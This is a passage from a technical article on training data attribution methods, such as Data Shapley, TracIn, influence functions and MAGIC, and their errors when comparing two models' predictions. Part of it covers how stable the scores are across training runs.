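Ghorbani and Zou prove that, up to a constant factor, this is the only formula with three properties. A point that never changes the output gets zero, interchangeable points get equal shares, and when two scores are added, each point's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two scores. The last property justifies the subtraction, since the gap is A's output plus the negative of B's.

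If both models in the three-point example predict 0 when they have no usable data, A's shares for P1, P2 and P3 are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Whichever of P1 and P2 is added first raises A's prediction from 0 to 1, and the other then changes nothing. In B, P2 raises the prediction by 1 whether it is added before P3 (from 0 to 1) or after it (from −1 to 0). P3 lowers it by 1 in both cases, so B's shares are 0, 1 and −1. Subtracting B's shares from A's gives the shares of the gap, which are 0.5, −0.5 and 1.

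The shares add up to the prediction gap only if both models have the same baseline. If B predicted 0.5 without usable data, while A still predicted 0, the shares would be 0.5, −0.25 and 1.25. Their sum is 1.5, and adding the difference between the two baselines, −0.5, gives the gap of 1. For neural networks, the baseline V(∅) is the output of an untrained network, which depends on its random initial parameters.

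The formula applies to any model, but computing it exactly requires retraining on every subset of the training data, and 50 points have more than 10¹⁵ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders, and stop retraining within an order once performance comes close to its value on the full dataset. Stopping early makes sense for overall performance because performance tends to level off as data accumulate, but it is riskier for a prediction gap, which can reach its final value early and then move away from it.

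### Tracing the training run

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, divide the change in a query's loss during one training run among the training points. In the exact version of their method, TracIn, each training step uses one training point. After each step, the method measures how much the loss on the query fell and credits the change to that point. Since every change is credited to some point, the credits add up to the loss at the start minus the loss at the end. The same procedure works for any other output, including the margin.

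The exact version requires the query to be known before training starts, and it cannot handle steps that use a batch of points, because there is no obvious way to split the change among them. Garima and colleagues therefore approximate each change by the learning rate times the product of two gradients, one for the query and one for the training point. In a test on handwritten digits, the approximate and actual changes per step had a correlation of 0.978. The usual version saves computation by evaluating the gradients only at a few saved checkpoints, so its credits only approximately add up to the total change.

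The baseline is the untrained model, so two networks with different initial parameters usually have a baseline gap. Two runs that fine-tune the same pretrained model have no baseline gap if they also start with the same last layer.

TracIn credits also depend on how long training lasts. Suppose both regressions in the three-point example start at zero and use all three points at every step, with a learning rate of 0.3. After 50 steps, A's coefficient has practically reached 1. B's is still zero, because P2 raises it by 0.1 at every step and P3 lowers it by 0.1. The three points' shares of the gap are 0.5, −4.5 and 5. After 100 steps, the models are practically the same, but the shares are 0.5, −9.5 and 10.

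Unlike the exact version, the checkpoint version ignores the order in which a run visited its training points. Garima and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the order changes from run to run. But if two runs differ only in that order, ignoring it leaves out the cause of their disagreement.

### Following a path from a baseline dataset

*Integrated Influence* keeps all the training inputs and changes their labels. It starts from a set of baseline labels, moves them gradually to the real ones, and adds up the effect of each label along the way. Let t run from 0 to 1, let ρᵢ(t) be the label of point i at stage t, and let θ_t be the parameters that minimise the training loss with those labels. The share of point i in the change of the output is

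−(1/n) · ∫₀¹ ∇f(q, θ_t)ᵀ H_t⁻¹ Jᵢ(t) ρᵢ′(t) dt.

Here H_t is the Hessian at stage t, and Jᵢ(t) is the rate at which the gradient of point i's loss changes with its label. The shares add up to the output with the real labels minus the output with the baseline labels if the model stays at a minimum along the whole path and the Hessian is invertible. In practice the method uses a few stages with one training pass per stage, so the total is approximate.

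The method gives shares of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 in the three-point example when the baseline labels are zero, the same as the weighted sum of labels. It gives 0, −0.5 and 0.5, which are the influence differences, when the baseline labels are each model's own predictions. *Integrated Influence* proves that, for squared error, influence functions implicitly use this second baseline. A model retrained on its own predictions does not change, so the baseline gap equals the full gap and the shares sum to zero.

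The paper's recommended baseline causes a problem when comparing two models. Its labels are the model's own predictions after brief training to do worse on the query while still fitting the training data. Models A and B would therefore have different baseline labels for the same training point, and probably different baseline outputs as well. Giving every point the same constant label would solve this if both models can fit a constant. However, the paper advises against constant labels because they are far from the real ones, and a longer path increases the approximation error.

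The method's accuracy has also varied widely. In one test, *Integrated Influence* summed the scores of random subsets of the data and compared the sums with the actual losses of models trained on those subsets. For linear regression with noisy training labels and nearly noise-free test labels, the method's rank correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for influence functions. For a small neural network on handwritten digits, the method's correlation was 0.16, compared with 0.10 for influence functions and 0.14 for TracIn.

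### Why the methods give different shares

The methods give the following results for the three-point example. The gap is 1, except in the representer row, where the penalty reduces it to 0.8.

| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 | Total | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence difference | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | How would the gap respond to slightly more weight on this point? |
| Weighted sum of labels | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | How much of the gap comes from this label being what it is instead of 0? |
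| Data Shapley | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | How much does this point change the gap, on average, as the dataset grows in random order? |
| TracIn, 50 steps | 0.5 | −4.5 | 5 | 1 | How much did training on this point move the gap in these two runs? |
| Representer values, λ = 1/12 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 2 | 0.8 | How much of the gap passes through this point's term in the last-layer weights? |

The methods differ most on P2. Its label adds 0.5 to both predictions, so the weighted sum gives it no share. Its Shapley share is negative because its presence matters more to B, where no other point can replace it, than to A, where P1 can.

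None of these shares predicts how removing a point would change the gap. P1 has a Shapley share of 0.5, but removing it leaves the gap at 1, because P2 alone still makes A predict 1. Near-duplicates cause the same problem in real datasets. Garima and colleagues point out that deleting one of several copies may have no effect even if the copies matter a lot together. Shapley values divide the credit equally among the copies, which is useful for assigning responsibility but not for choosing a single point to delete.

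A correct total is also weak evidence that the individual shares are right. In the example, adding one third to each influence difference gives a total of 1 as well.

### When one model has extra training data

A gap has a clearer cause when B is model A retrained with added data. If both models meet the assumptions of the influence function, the added points account for the whole gap. Suppose that A has n training points and B also has a set S of new ones. Adding a point to A's training set means raising its weight from 0 to 1/n, so

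D(q) ≈ −(1/n) · Σ I_A(z, q), summed over the points z in S.

This calculation needs only A's scores and no subtraction. *How to Achieve Higher Accuracy with Less Training Points?* (2025) uses the same approach to estimate how added data would change a prediction. Each term is one training point's share of the estimated gap, so the shares are useful only if the estimate is close to the real gap.

Estimating the gap from both models gives a rough check on the linear approximation. In the earlier one-parameter example, the true effect of adding the label 6 was 1.5. The estimate from the model trained on all three labels was 1, and the estimate from the old model, trained only on the labels 1 and 2, is (6 − 1.5)/2 = 2.25. The true effect always lies between the two estimates when one point is added to a least-squares regression. This is not guaranteed for groups of points, but two estimates that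 are far apart are a sign that the linear approximation has failed.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known test of group estimates. Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on five datasets and built 1,700 groups for each, containing 0.25% to 25% of the training points. They chose most of the groups to be hard cases, such as clusters of similar points. The summed scores ranked the groups much as retraining did, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but they often differed greatly in size from the effects found by retraining. The sums usually underestimated the effect of removing a group, and Koh and colleagues note that they tend to overestimate the effect of adding one. The estimates are therefore better for identifying which of several data sources moved a prediction most than for measuring how far that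 source moved it.

Copies of a single point show why the errors grow. For least squares, the true effect of removing m copies is the summed estimate divided by 1 − mh, where h is the leverage of each copy. If h is 0.01, the true effect is about 1.01 times the estimate for removing one copy and ten times the estimate for removing 90. When adding copies, the divisor is 1 + mh, with the leverage measured in the old model, so the estimate for 90 new copies is almost twice the true effect. The same kind of error arises when points are similar but not identical. Koh and colleagues also construct groups for which the estimated effect has the wrong sign.

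In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) correct each score for the point's own leverage before adding the scores. In their tests, which removed 0.1% to 5% of the training data from linear classifiers, ordinary sums typically underestimated the effect, especially when the model had about as many parameters as training points. The corrected sums were close to the true values. But their proof assumes that different points overlap little, and for the 90 copies, the correction would raise the estimate by only 1%.

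Heo, Yun and colleagues instead add a term for each pair of points (*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, 2026). They tested groups of similar points on six combinations of dataset and model, including neural networks. The rank correlation between the ordinary sums and the results of retraining ranged from strong to nearly zero, and the extra term raised it by up to 0.67. The term comes from the curvature of the output as the parameters change, so it helps when the output is a loss. In a linear model the margin has no such curvature, so the correction is zero even though similar points still overlap.

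A small total can hide large effects that cancel out. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) show this by splitting groups of training points into two clusters. In one group of handwritten digits, the two clusters had opposite effects on the loss for several digit classes. If an update seems to leave a prediction unchanged, its new points may still have strong, opposing effects on it. Choi and colleagues also found that the summed estimates tended to be less accurate for groups whose members had more varied effects.

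With neural networks, the added data may not be the only cause of the gap. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model on three text-classification tasks, then added data and fine-tuned the original pretrained model again. Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points, but 3.0% to 3.4% of test items changed from right to wrong. For accuracy to rise, even more items must have changed from wrong to right, so the two models disagreed on at least 8% to 10% of items.

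Some of this churn came from restarting at the pretrained model. When Schumann and colleagues continued training from the old model on the same enlarged dataset, accuracy was about the same, but only 1.6% to 2.8% of items changed from right to wrong. On one of the tasks, the restarted model's parameters ended up three times as far from the old model's as the continued model's did. The sum of influence scores estimates the effect of a small move away from the old parameters, so it is better suited to continued training than to a restart.

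## How do the approximations distort a comparison?

Restarting from the pretrained model is one of several ways in which real training departs from the assumptions behind influence scores. Each departure adds an error, and an influence difference contains the errors from both models. If A's score is off by e_A and B's by e_B, the difference is off by e_A − e_B, so the errors cancel only if they are equal. Even errors in the same direction can create a false difference. If a method halves A's scores but reduces B's by only a fifth, a training point with a true score of 10 in both models gets scores of 5 and 8, and the difference is −3 instead of zero. The sign of the difference is easiest to get wrong when the true scores are close. If they are 100 and 96, a 5% error in the first can reverse the sign.

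Published accuracy tests often miss such errors because most use rank correlations, which do not change when every score is wrong by the same factor. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) had to rescale the predictions of two widely used methods before plotting them beside the true losses, because the predictions were not of the right order of magnitude. Such scores can still rank one model's training points, but subtracting them from another model's scores is risky.

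### From retraining to the computed score

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the gap between a computed score and the leave-one-out effect into five parts.

The first approximation concerns where retraining starts. The leave-one-out effect usually means retraining from the initial parameters, whereas the influence formula describes a small move away from the trained ones. Both give the same result if the loss has a single minimum, but a neural network's loss has many. Suppose that model A predicts a·u + b·v and trains by gradient descent from a = b = 0 on two points (u, v, target), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). It ends at a = b = 1. Without the second point, b keeps its starting value, which is 0 if retraining starts from zero and 1 if it starts from the fitted model. Removing the point therefore lowers A's prediction at the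 query u = 0, v = 1 by 1 if retraining starts from zero, but leaves it unchanged if retraining starts from the fitted model. The influence score is zero because A fits the point exactly, so it matches only the effect of retraining from the fitted model.

Suppose model B predicts c·(u + v), with one coefficient for both features. Training on the first point alone brings c to 1, so removing the second point does not change c, wherever training starts. A's score leaves out the effect of retraining from scratch. B's score has no such error, so subtracting the two scores leaves A's whole error in the difference.

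The second part comes from damping, the small constant λ added to the Hessian to make it safe to invert. This is equivalent to retraining with an added penalty (λ/2)·‖θ − θ_s‖², which keeps the parameters θ close to their trained values θ_s. The penalty's effect depends on each model's curvature.

The third distortion comes from unfinished training. Training for most networks stops before the gradient reaches zero, so retraining from θ_s without a point z both removes the effect of z and trains the model for longer on everything else. Bae and colleagues treat the extra training as a nuisance. In a comparison, the two models can be at different distances from convergence, so the extra training may affect them by different amounts.

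The fourth part is the error from extrapolating linearly from a small change in weight to a full removal. In the three-point example, this error occurred only in model B, so the subtraction removed none of it. The last part is the error of the iterative solver. A solver that stops early has not converged in the flattest directions, and stopping LiSSA early has an effect like adding damping. Koh and Liang had reported that LiSSA was more accurate than the conjugate gradient method, but Bae and colleagues found that the software had used different damping strengths for the two solvers.

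Bae and colleagues measured the five parts by deleting 20 random training points, one at a time, and recording how far each step moved the model's outputs on the training data. All five parts were small for logistic regression. The first three dominated in the neural networks, which predicted numerical quantities, reconstructed or classified images, or modelled language. For most networks, the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. In a small language model that trained for only ten epochs, unfinished training contributed the most.

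The size of each part also depends on the training procedure. In a small network for handwritten digits, linearisation error fell as the network became wider, the effect of unfinished training fell as training went on, and all five parts shrank as weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) increased. If A and B differ in width, training length or weight decay, their errors probably differ in size too. Two runs that differ only in their seed should have errors of similar typical size, but their errors for a particular training point can still differ.

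### What the scores approximate in a neural network

The two small errors are the only ones that separate a computed score from a different quantity, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It comes from finding the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) · Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θ_s) − (1/n) · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ_s‖².

The first term, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the model's predictions on the training data have moved from the trained model's. For squared error and cross-entropy, minimising it is equivalent to training on the trained model's predictions instead of the real labels. The second term pushes the model to fit z worse, and the third is the damping penalty. Since θ_s minimises the first and third terms, the model would stay at θ_s without the second, however early its original training stopped.

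Influence scores for neural networks therefore estimate the effect of adjusting the trained model to fit z worse while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their current values. The table shows how influence estimates correlate with three measured changes in test loss on handwritten digits. Pearson correlations come first, with rank correlations in brackets.

| Measured change | Fully connected | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
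|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | −0.55 (0.01) | −0.19 (0.12) | −0.16 (−0.08) | 0.45 (−0.07) | 0.09 (−0.06) |
| Retrained from the trained parameters | 0.22 (0.35) | 0.32 (0.25) | 0.51 (0.58) | −0.28 (−0.51) | 0.02 (0.09) |
| PBRF | 0.98 (0.99) | 0.93 (0.52) | 0.99 (0.99) | 0.98 (0.77) | 0.81 (0.76) |

With about 20 deletions per network, the differences among the low values mean little, but the contrast with the last row is clear.

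If each model's scores approximate its own PBRF, the influence difference approximates how the prediction gap would change if both finished models were adjusted in this way. Each model would stay close to its own predictions, including those on which A and B already disagree. The influence difference therefore describes the two models as they are, and is weak evidence about the gap that would have existed if z had never been in the data. Bae and colleagues tested the scores of single models, not differences between models, and a high correlation does not guarantee that two models' scores are on the same scale.

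Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found a similar limit without assuming that the loss is convex. They prove that if the Hessian is invertible, the slightly reweighted loss has a stationary point near the trained parameters, and the influence formula approximates its position correctly. However, training is not guaranteed to reach that point.

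They then measured how long the scores remain useful. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they trained with and without a slightly lower weight on one training point, keeping the data order and all other random choices the same. For BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, the scores predicted changes in test loss well after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell and then fluctuated around zero. For an image classifier, the correlation was lower from the start and also faded. In a related experiment that raised the weight of 16 points, the gap between the parameters and those of the unmodified run grew exponentially with the sum of the learning rates over the steps taken. An influence difference is therefore reliable only while both models' scores are, so if A's scores hold for 100 steps and B's for 1,000, their difference holds for at most 100.

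### Depth, width and weight decay

Much of the doubt about influence functions in deep learning comes from *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020). They first tested an iris-flower classifier small enough that they could invert its exact Hessian. The rank correlation between influence scores and retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

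Results for larger networks were similar, with exceptions. For the handwritten digit that each model predicted worst, the Pearson correlation was 0.95 in a network of 2,600 parameters and 0.24 in a 50-layer ResNet. Weight decay did not always help, since three of the five architectures tested on CIFAR-10 had higher correlations without it. The query also mattered, as the rank correlation for one small network ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images.

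Later work changed how these results are interpreted more than it changed the results themselves. Basu and colleagues retrained from the trained parameters, so their reference included the effect of extra training. On ImageNet, where the correlations were below 0.15, two more epochs on the full dataset changed the loss on one test image by 0.679. They acknowledged that such changes could outweigh the effect of removing a single image. Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between network depth and any of the five parts of the error they measured. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) cites Epifano and colleagues, who attribute part of the fragility to the design of the evaluation, and an earlier paper by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, which attributes much of the leave-one-out error to randomness in initialisation and training.

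Whatever the cause, the scores are more reliable for some architectures than for others. If A is a small network whose scores closely match the effects of retraining and B is a deep network whose scores barely match them, many of the largest influence differences may come from errors in B's scores.

### How damping changes the difference

The inverse Hessian divides the gradient in each direction of parameter space by the curvature of the training loss in that direction. Damping adds λ to the curvature before the division. Suppose the curvature in one direction is 0.001 in model A and 0.1 in model B. The table shows the factor by which each model's inverse Hessian multiplies the gradients in that direction.

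| Damping | Factor in A | Factor in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 9.9 | 490 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 9.1 | 82 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 6.7 | 13 |

The three positive values all appear in published experiments. Bae and colleagues used 0.001, Heo and colleagues used 0.01 as their default, and Li and colleagues used 0.05 in their search for mislabelled images. Damping of 0.01 divides A's factor by 11 but B's by only 1.1, so the same damping constant affects the two models very unequally.

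Damping can even reverse the sign of the influence difference. A score also depends on the product of the query gradient and the training gradient. Suppose this product has size 1 in A and 50 in B, and both scores are positive. Without damping, the scores are 1,000 and 500, and the difference is +500. With damping of 0.01, they are 91 and 455, and the difference is −364.

Removing the damping is not the answer, because a real training run never has time to move fully along the flattest directions. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, estimate how far it does move. If the curvature σ and the learning rate η stay roughly constant over K steps, the factor 1/σ becomes

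(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ,

which behaves much like 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK). With a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, this gives damping of 0.01. The formula then gives factors of 95 for A and 10 for B, a difference of 85. The damped difference of 82 is therefore about right for two models that both trained this way, and the undamped 990 describes runs that never took place.

If A trained ten times as long, however, its factor would be 632, but damping of 0.01 would still give 91. The appropriate constant for A would then be 0.001, which gives 500. Using the same constant for both models makes sense if their learning rates and numbers of steps match. Otherwise each model needs its own.

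The Hessian can also have negative curvature, which damping cannot always correct. In the image classifier that Schioppa and colleagues studied, the lowest curvature was about −5, while the regularisation was on the order of 0.0001. Damping large enough to make the curvature positive in every direction would be much larger than the original curvature in most of them. They instead keep only the directions with the largest absolute curvature and hold the parameters fixed in the rest.

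Many users tune the damping constant. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports that, as damping increases, accuracy often rises to a single peak and then falls, and it proposes a way to choose the value without retraining. The two models may peak at different damping values. The paper also measures accuracy with a correlation, so the value that best ranks one model's training points may still give scores of the wrong size. It is worth checking whether the largest influence differences keep their signs over a range of damping values.

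### Approximating the Hessian

Large networks also need a simpler matrix in place of the Hessian. Hong and colleagues separate the usual simplifications into steps. The first replaces the Hessian with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but ignores the curvature of the outputs as a function of the parameters. This matrix has no negative curvature if the loss is convex in the outputs, as most common losses are. The omitted part is weighted by the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, so it is negligible if the model fits every training point almost perfectly. If A fits the training data closely and B does not, the simplification is accurate for A but possibly poor for B.

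The next step drops interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own smaller matrix to invert. K-FAC also treats a layer's inputs as statistically independent of the gradients that flow back into it, which reduces each layer's matrix to a product of two much smaller ones. This independence assumption makes the estimated curvature of the loss wrong in many directions. EK-FAC re-estimates the curvature in each of K-FAC's directions but keeps the directions themselves.

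Hong and colleagues compared Hessian approximations on small networks that classify 8×8-pixel images of digits. Closer approximations consistently gave better influence scores, and K-FAC's errors in steepness caused most of the loss in accuracy. Working with language models and compressed gradients, Sindlinger and colleagues found that EK-FAC's correction did not clearly improve attribution, and used plain K-FAC. The result from small networks may therefore not carry over to large models.

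Using the same approximation for both models avoids a mismatch of method, but the approximation errors can still differ between the models. A quick test is to recompute the influence differences with a second approximation. If a training point's influence difference changes sign, that difference is too uncertain to support an explanation.

### Do both scores describe the same change?

Even exact scores can be impossible to compare if they describe different hypothetical changes. Li and colleagues call this specification mismatch and distinguish it from approximation error. A specification has three parts: the behaviour to measure (such as the loss or the margin), the intervention on the training point (such as removing it or raising its weight), and the training process that turns the intervention into a new model.

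They tested the three parts in the FashionMNIST clothing experiment from the earlier discussion of output functions, using a model whose single minimum they could compute almost exactly. Each run had 20,000 training images, and they ranked 1,000 candidate points for each of 1,000 queries. As noted there, changing the measured behaviour altered the rankings substantially.

Li and colleagues compared two interventions, removing a training point and raising its weight, by refitting the model. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.98 for the smallest increase in weight and 0.77 for the largest, while the overlap in the top 5% of points fell from 94% to 59%. The signs matched for only 75% to 78% of points, even when the rankings were almost identical. This would be a minor problem for ranking one model's training points, but it matters more for an influence difference, because the sign shows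 whether a point widens or narrows the gap between the two models' predictions. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the rankings based on removal and on extra weight were unrelated (−0.05 and 0.06 in the two reported comparisons).

The training process mattered most. One gradient step gave rankings similar to those from five steps (τ = 0.96) but almost unrelated to those from the inverse Hessian.

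Li and colleagues also held the specification fixed and varied only the size of the change. The linear estimates ranked points less accurately as the change grew, except when the output was itself linear in the parameters. Smaller changes or a better estimate can reduce this ordinary approximation error, but they can't fix a mismatch.

When A and B have different training procedures, the same specification can involve different numerical settings. "Retrain each model by its own procedure without z" is one specification for both, although the learning rates and the number of steps differ. Similarly, in the damping example, describing the same hypothetical change may require two different constants.

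The choice of gradient for the training point can also create a mismatch. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each answer. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but less than 10% when 50 documents did. EK-FAC fell from about 70% to 45%.

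Part of the problem is that the model's confidence shrinks the gradient of the log loss for training documents as well as queries. Once the model has learned a fact, the tokens that state it have almost no gradient. Yu and colleagues replaced the log loss with the negative log-odds and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, these changes raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

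As with any closely fitted training point, the original scores measure the effect of giving a document extra weight, not whether it taught the model the fact. If A has learned a document thoroughly and B has not, the ordinary loss will tend to make the document look more influential in B, while the log-odds may make it look more influential in A. Which measure to use depends on what the comparison is meant to explain, but it has to be the same for both models.

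### Methods that follow the training run

Two newer methods avoid several of these errors by using the training run itself instead of only the final parameters. SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues built on the run-length formula above, divides training into segments. Within each segment, it averages the gradients and the approximate Hessian over a few saved checkpoints, then uses the formula to estimate how z moved the parameters. It then estimates how much of that movement remains after the later segments. Later training shrinks the movement in each direction by the factor e^(−ηKσ), which removes most of it in steep directions and little of it in flat ones.

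SOURCE does not require assuming convergence or picking a damping constant by hand. Its scores for each model account for that model's learning rates and training length, which a comparison between different training procedures requires. SOURCE can also handle models trained on one dataset and then another, because it can score a point from the first stage separately.

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE by adding up its scores over random halves of the training data and comparing the totals with the outputs of models retrained on those halves. When each method used a single trained model, SOURCE had the highest rank correlation on every task. Its advantage was largest for networks that had trained for only three epochs or in two stages. SOURCE multiplies the compute of EK-FAC influence functions by the number of checkpoints, which was at most six in the experiments. A faster version multiplies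 it only by the number of segments, usually two or three. SOURCE was less reliable in tests by Yu and colleagues, where it found less than 35% of the documents from which the model had learned each invented fact.

MAGIC computes the influence function exactly for one run with a fixed seed. It starts from the gradient of the query's output at the final parameters and works backwards through the run. At each step, it calculates how the weights of the points in that batch affected the output, then carries the gradient back through the update. It adds up these contributions over all the steps to give each training point one score. The calculation doesn't need an inverse Hessian, damping or convergence, so only linearisation remains of the five parts.

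Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data and retrained with the same seed. The rank correlation between their method's predicted losses and the actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters that they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. The predicted losses were also close to the actual ones in size, as subtraction requires. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the effects stopped being linear.

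Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for the CIFAR-10 classifier. Each model needs its own backward pass, so computing the influence differences for one query takes about as much computation as six to ten training runs if the models are of similar size. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one backward pass can handle any weighted sum of queries. Two passes, one per model, are therefore enough to find the training points that widen or narrow the average gap over a group of queries, although opposite effects on different queries would cancel.

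To recover separate scores for many queries, Chen and colleagues measure a few well-chosen sums and estimate each query's list of scores from them. One version, MAGE, minimises the error in the scores, and another, SPELL, is designed to predict the order of retraining effects. Each outperformed existing alternatives at its own task. Both versions project the true list onto the measured sums, which can only shorten it. If the estimate keeps 90% of the length of A's list and 60% of B's, two identical lists will appear to differ. MAGE is the more natural choice for subtraction, but the shortening still needs checking in both models.

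MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that small changes in the data weights must not cause large changes in the gradient with respect to those weights. Many standard procedures do not meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of preliminary training are often enough to fix the problem, but the scores then ignore the data from those steps. Changing the procedure can also change the predictions, so the modified versions of A and B may no longer disagree on the query. Long runs are also difficult because the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards is never rescaled and overflows over a full run (*MathaMAGICal*, 2026). Because MAGIC fixes the seed, its scores are exact only for the particular runs that produced A and B.

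## How much do influence scores differ between runs of the same training procedure?

An influence difference between two training procedures is hard to interpret without a baseline. The natural baseline is the difference between two runs of the same procedure that differ only in their random seed. Suppose a training point scores 5 in model A and 1 in model B. If a second run of A's procedure also gives that point a score of 1, the difference of 4 isn't evidence that the two procedures use the point differently.

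Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured this baseline for seven kinds of influence score. They trained a small convolutional network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with 1,000 training images and 200 queries, and repeated the experiment on handwritten letters (A or B) with about 800 training images. The classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate. They varied one factor at a time (initial parameters, data order or batch size). Four seeds gave six pairs of models, and for each query they compared the two models' scores over the training set. The table gives the digit results as Pearson correlations and as the overlap between the two models' top-scoring 10% of training examples, which would be about 10% by chance.

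| Score | Correlation, new initial parameters | Overlap | Correlation, new data order | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.04 | 19% | 0.11 | 17% |
| Influence function | 0.02 | 26% | 0.07 | 33% |
| TracIn, exact | 0.57 | 55% | 0.35 | 19% |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.78 | 56% | 0.85 | 79% |
| Representer values | 0.86 | 62% | 0.97 | 84% |
| Product of final gradients | 0.78 | 59% | 0.93 | 82% |
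| Cosine of final gradients | 0.96 | 55% | 0.98 | 71% |

Scores from influence functions had almost no correlation between runs (0.023, and 0.000 on the letters), yet the top tenths overlapped by 26%, which is more than such low correlations would suggest. Badly fitted points may get large scores in every run but with a sign that changes, though Karthikeyan and Søgaard did not test this. If the same points had the largest scores in absolute value in two runs but the signs were random, the correlation would be zero and the top tenths would still overlap by about half. Such sign changes would be especially damaging to an influence difference, because scores of +5 and −5 differ by 10.

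The leave-one-out effects were just as unstable, although each pair of runs with and without the point started from the same initial parameters. Sharing a start does not cancel the randomness, because removing a point changes the training steps from when it would first have appeared, and small changes early in training are enough to make runs diverge. The measured effect therefore combines the point's influence with this divergence, so retraining once without a point is a poor check on its influence difference.

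Later experiments found the same problem. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, used training sets of only 150 digits and 500 CIFAR-10 images so that they could examine every pair of training point and query. They trained ten networks with each point and ten without it, kept five late checkpoints from each run, and tested whether the point's effect could be distinguished from the noise. When the initial parameters varied, the leave-one-out effects had an average p-value of 0.33 on the digits and 0.69 on CIFAR-10. When only the composition of the batches varied, the averages were 0.03 and 0.49. Pure noise should give an average of 0.5, and 0.69 is well above that, so these p-values are more useful for comparing conditions than as exact probabilities. Larger models were noisier. With the batches varying, the average on the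 digits rose from 0.03 for a two-layer network to 0.37 for a three-layer one and 0.79 for a vision transformer. Most of the experiments contained some pairs with a stable effect, but these were rare.

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a network on handwritten digits twice, swapping the order of just two training images of the same class between runs. One of the images had a high influence score when it came first and a much lower one when it came second. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn each selected sets of influential points that were inconsistent across several seeds.

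### Why a stable score can still be wrong

Scores that are more stable between runs are not always better at finding poisoned data. Karthikeyan and Søgaard added a small trigger pattern to 100 training images of 0 and relabelled them as 1, so that a network would learn to read any 0 with the trigger as a 1. The poisoned training images should then score highest when the query is a 0 with the trigger. With scores averaged over 20 networks, every method tested found the poisoned digits. On the letters, both versions of TracIn succeeded, but influence functions, representer values and gradient products failed. (The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the gradient cosine did.) Yet representer values were more stable on the letters than exact TracIn, with a correlation across initial parameters of 0.63 against 0.35.

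A score that doesn't depend on the model, such as the pixel similarity between two images, is perfectly stable across runs but can't explain why two models disagree. Gradient scores may be stable partly for the same reason. In a two-class problem, a plain gradient product tends to give one sign to training points of the query's class and the opposite sign to the rest. If two runs' scores had only this class pattern in common, they could still be highly correlated, but their top tenths would overlap by only about 20%, since each would be a random fifth of one class. On the letters, the gradient cosine had a correlation of 0.96 and an overlap of 35%. The runs' scores therefore had more in common than the class pattern, but much less than the correlation suggests.

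Nguyen and colleagues warn against scores that are more stable than the effects they are meant to estimate. In their experiment on digits, the gradient cosine was more stable than the leave-one-out effect when the initial parameters varied, with an average p-value of 0.003 compared with 0.33. In the same experiment, none of the kinds of score, when averaged over runs, correlated with the average leave-one-out effect.

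Accurate influence scores can still differ between runs, because the two models may respond differently to extra weight on the same training point. A low correlation between runs can come from these real differences or from errors in the scores, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

### Why self-influence is more stable

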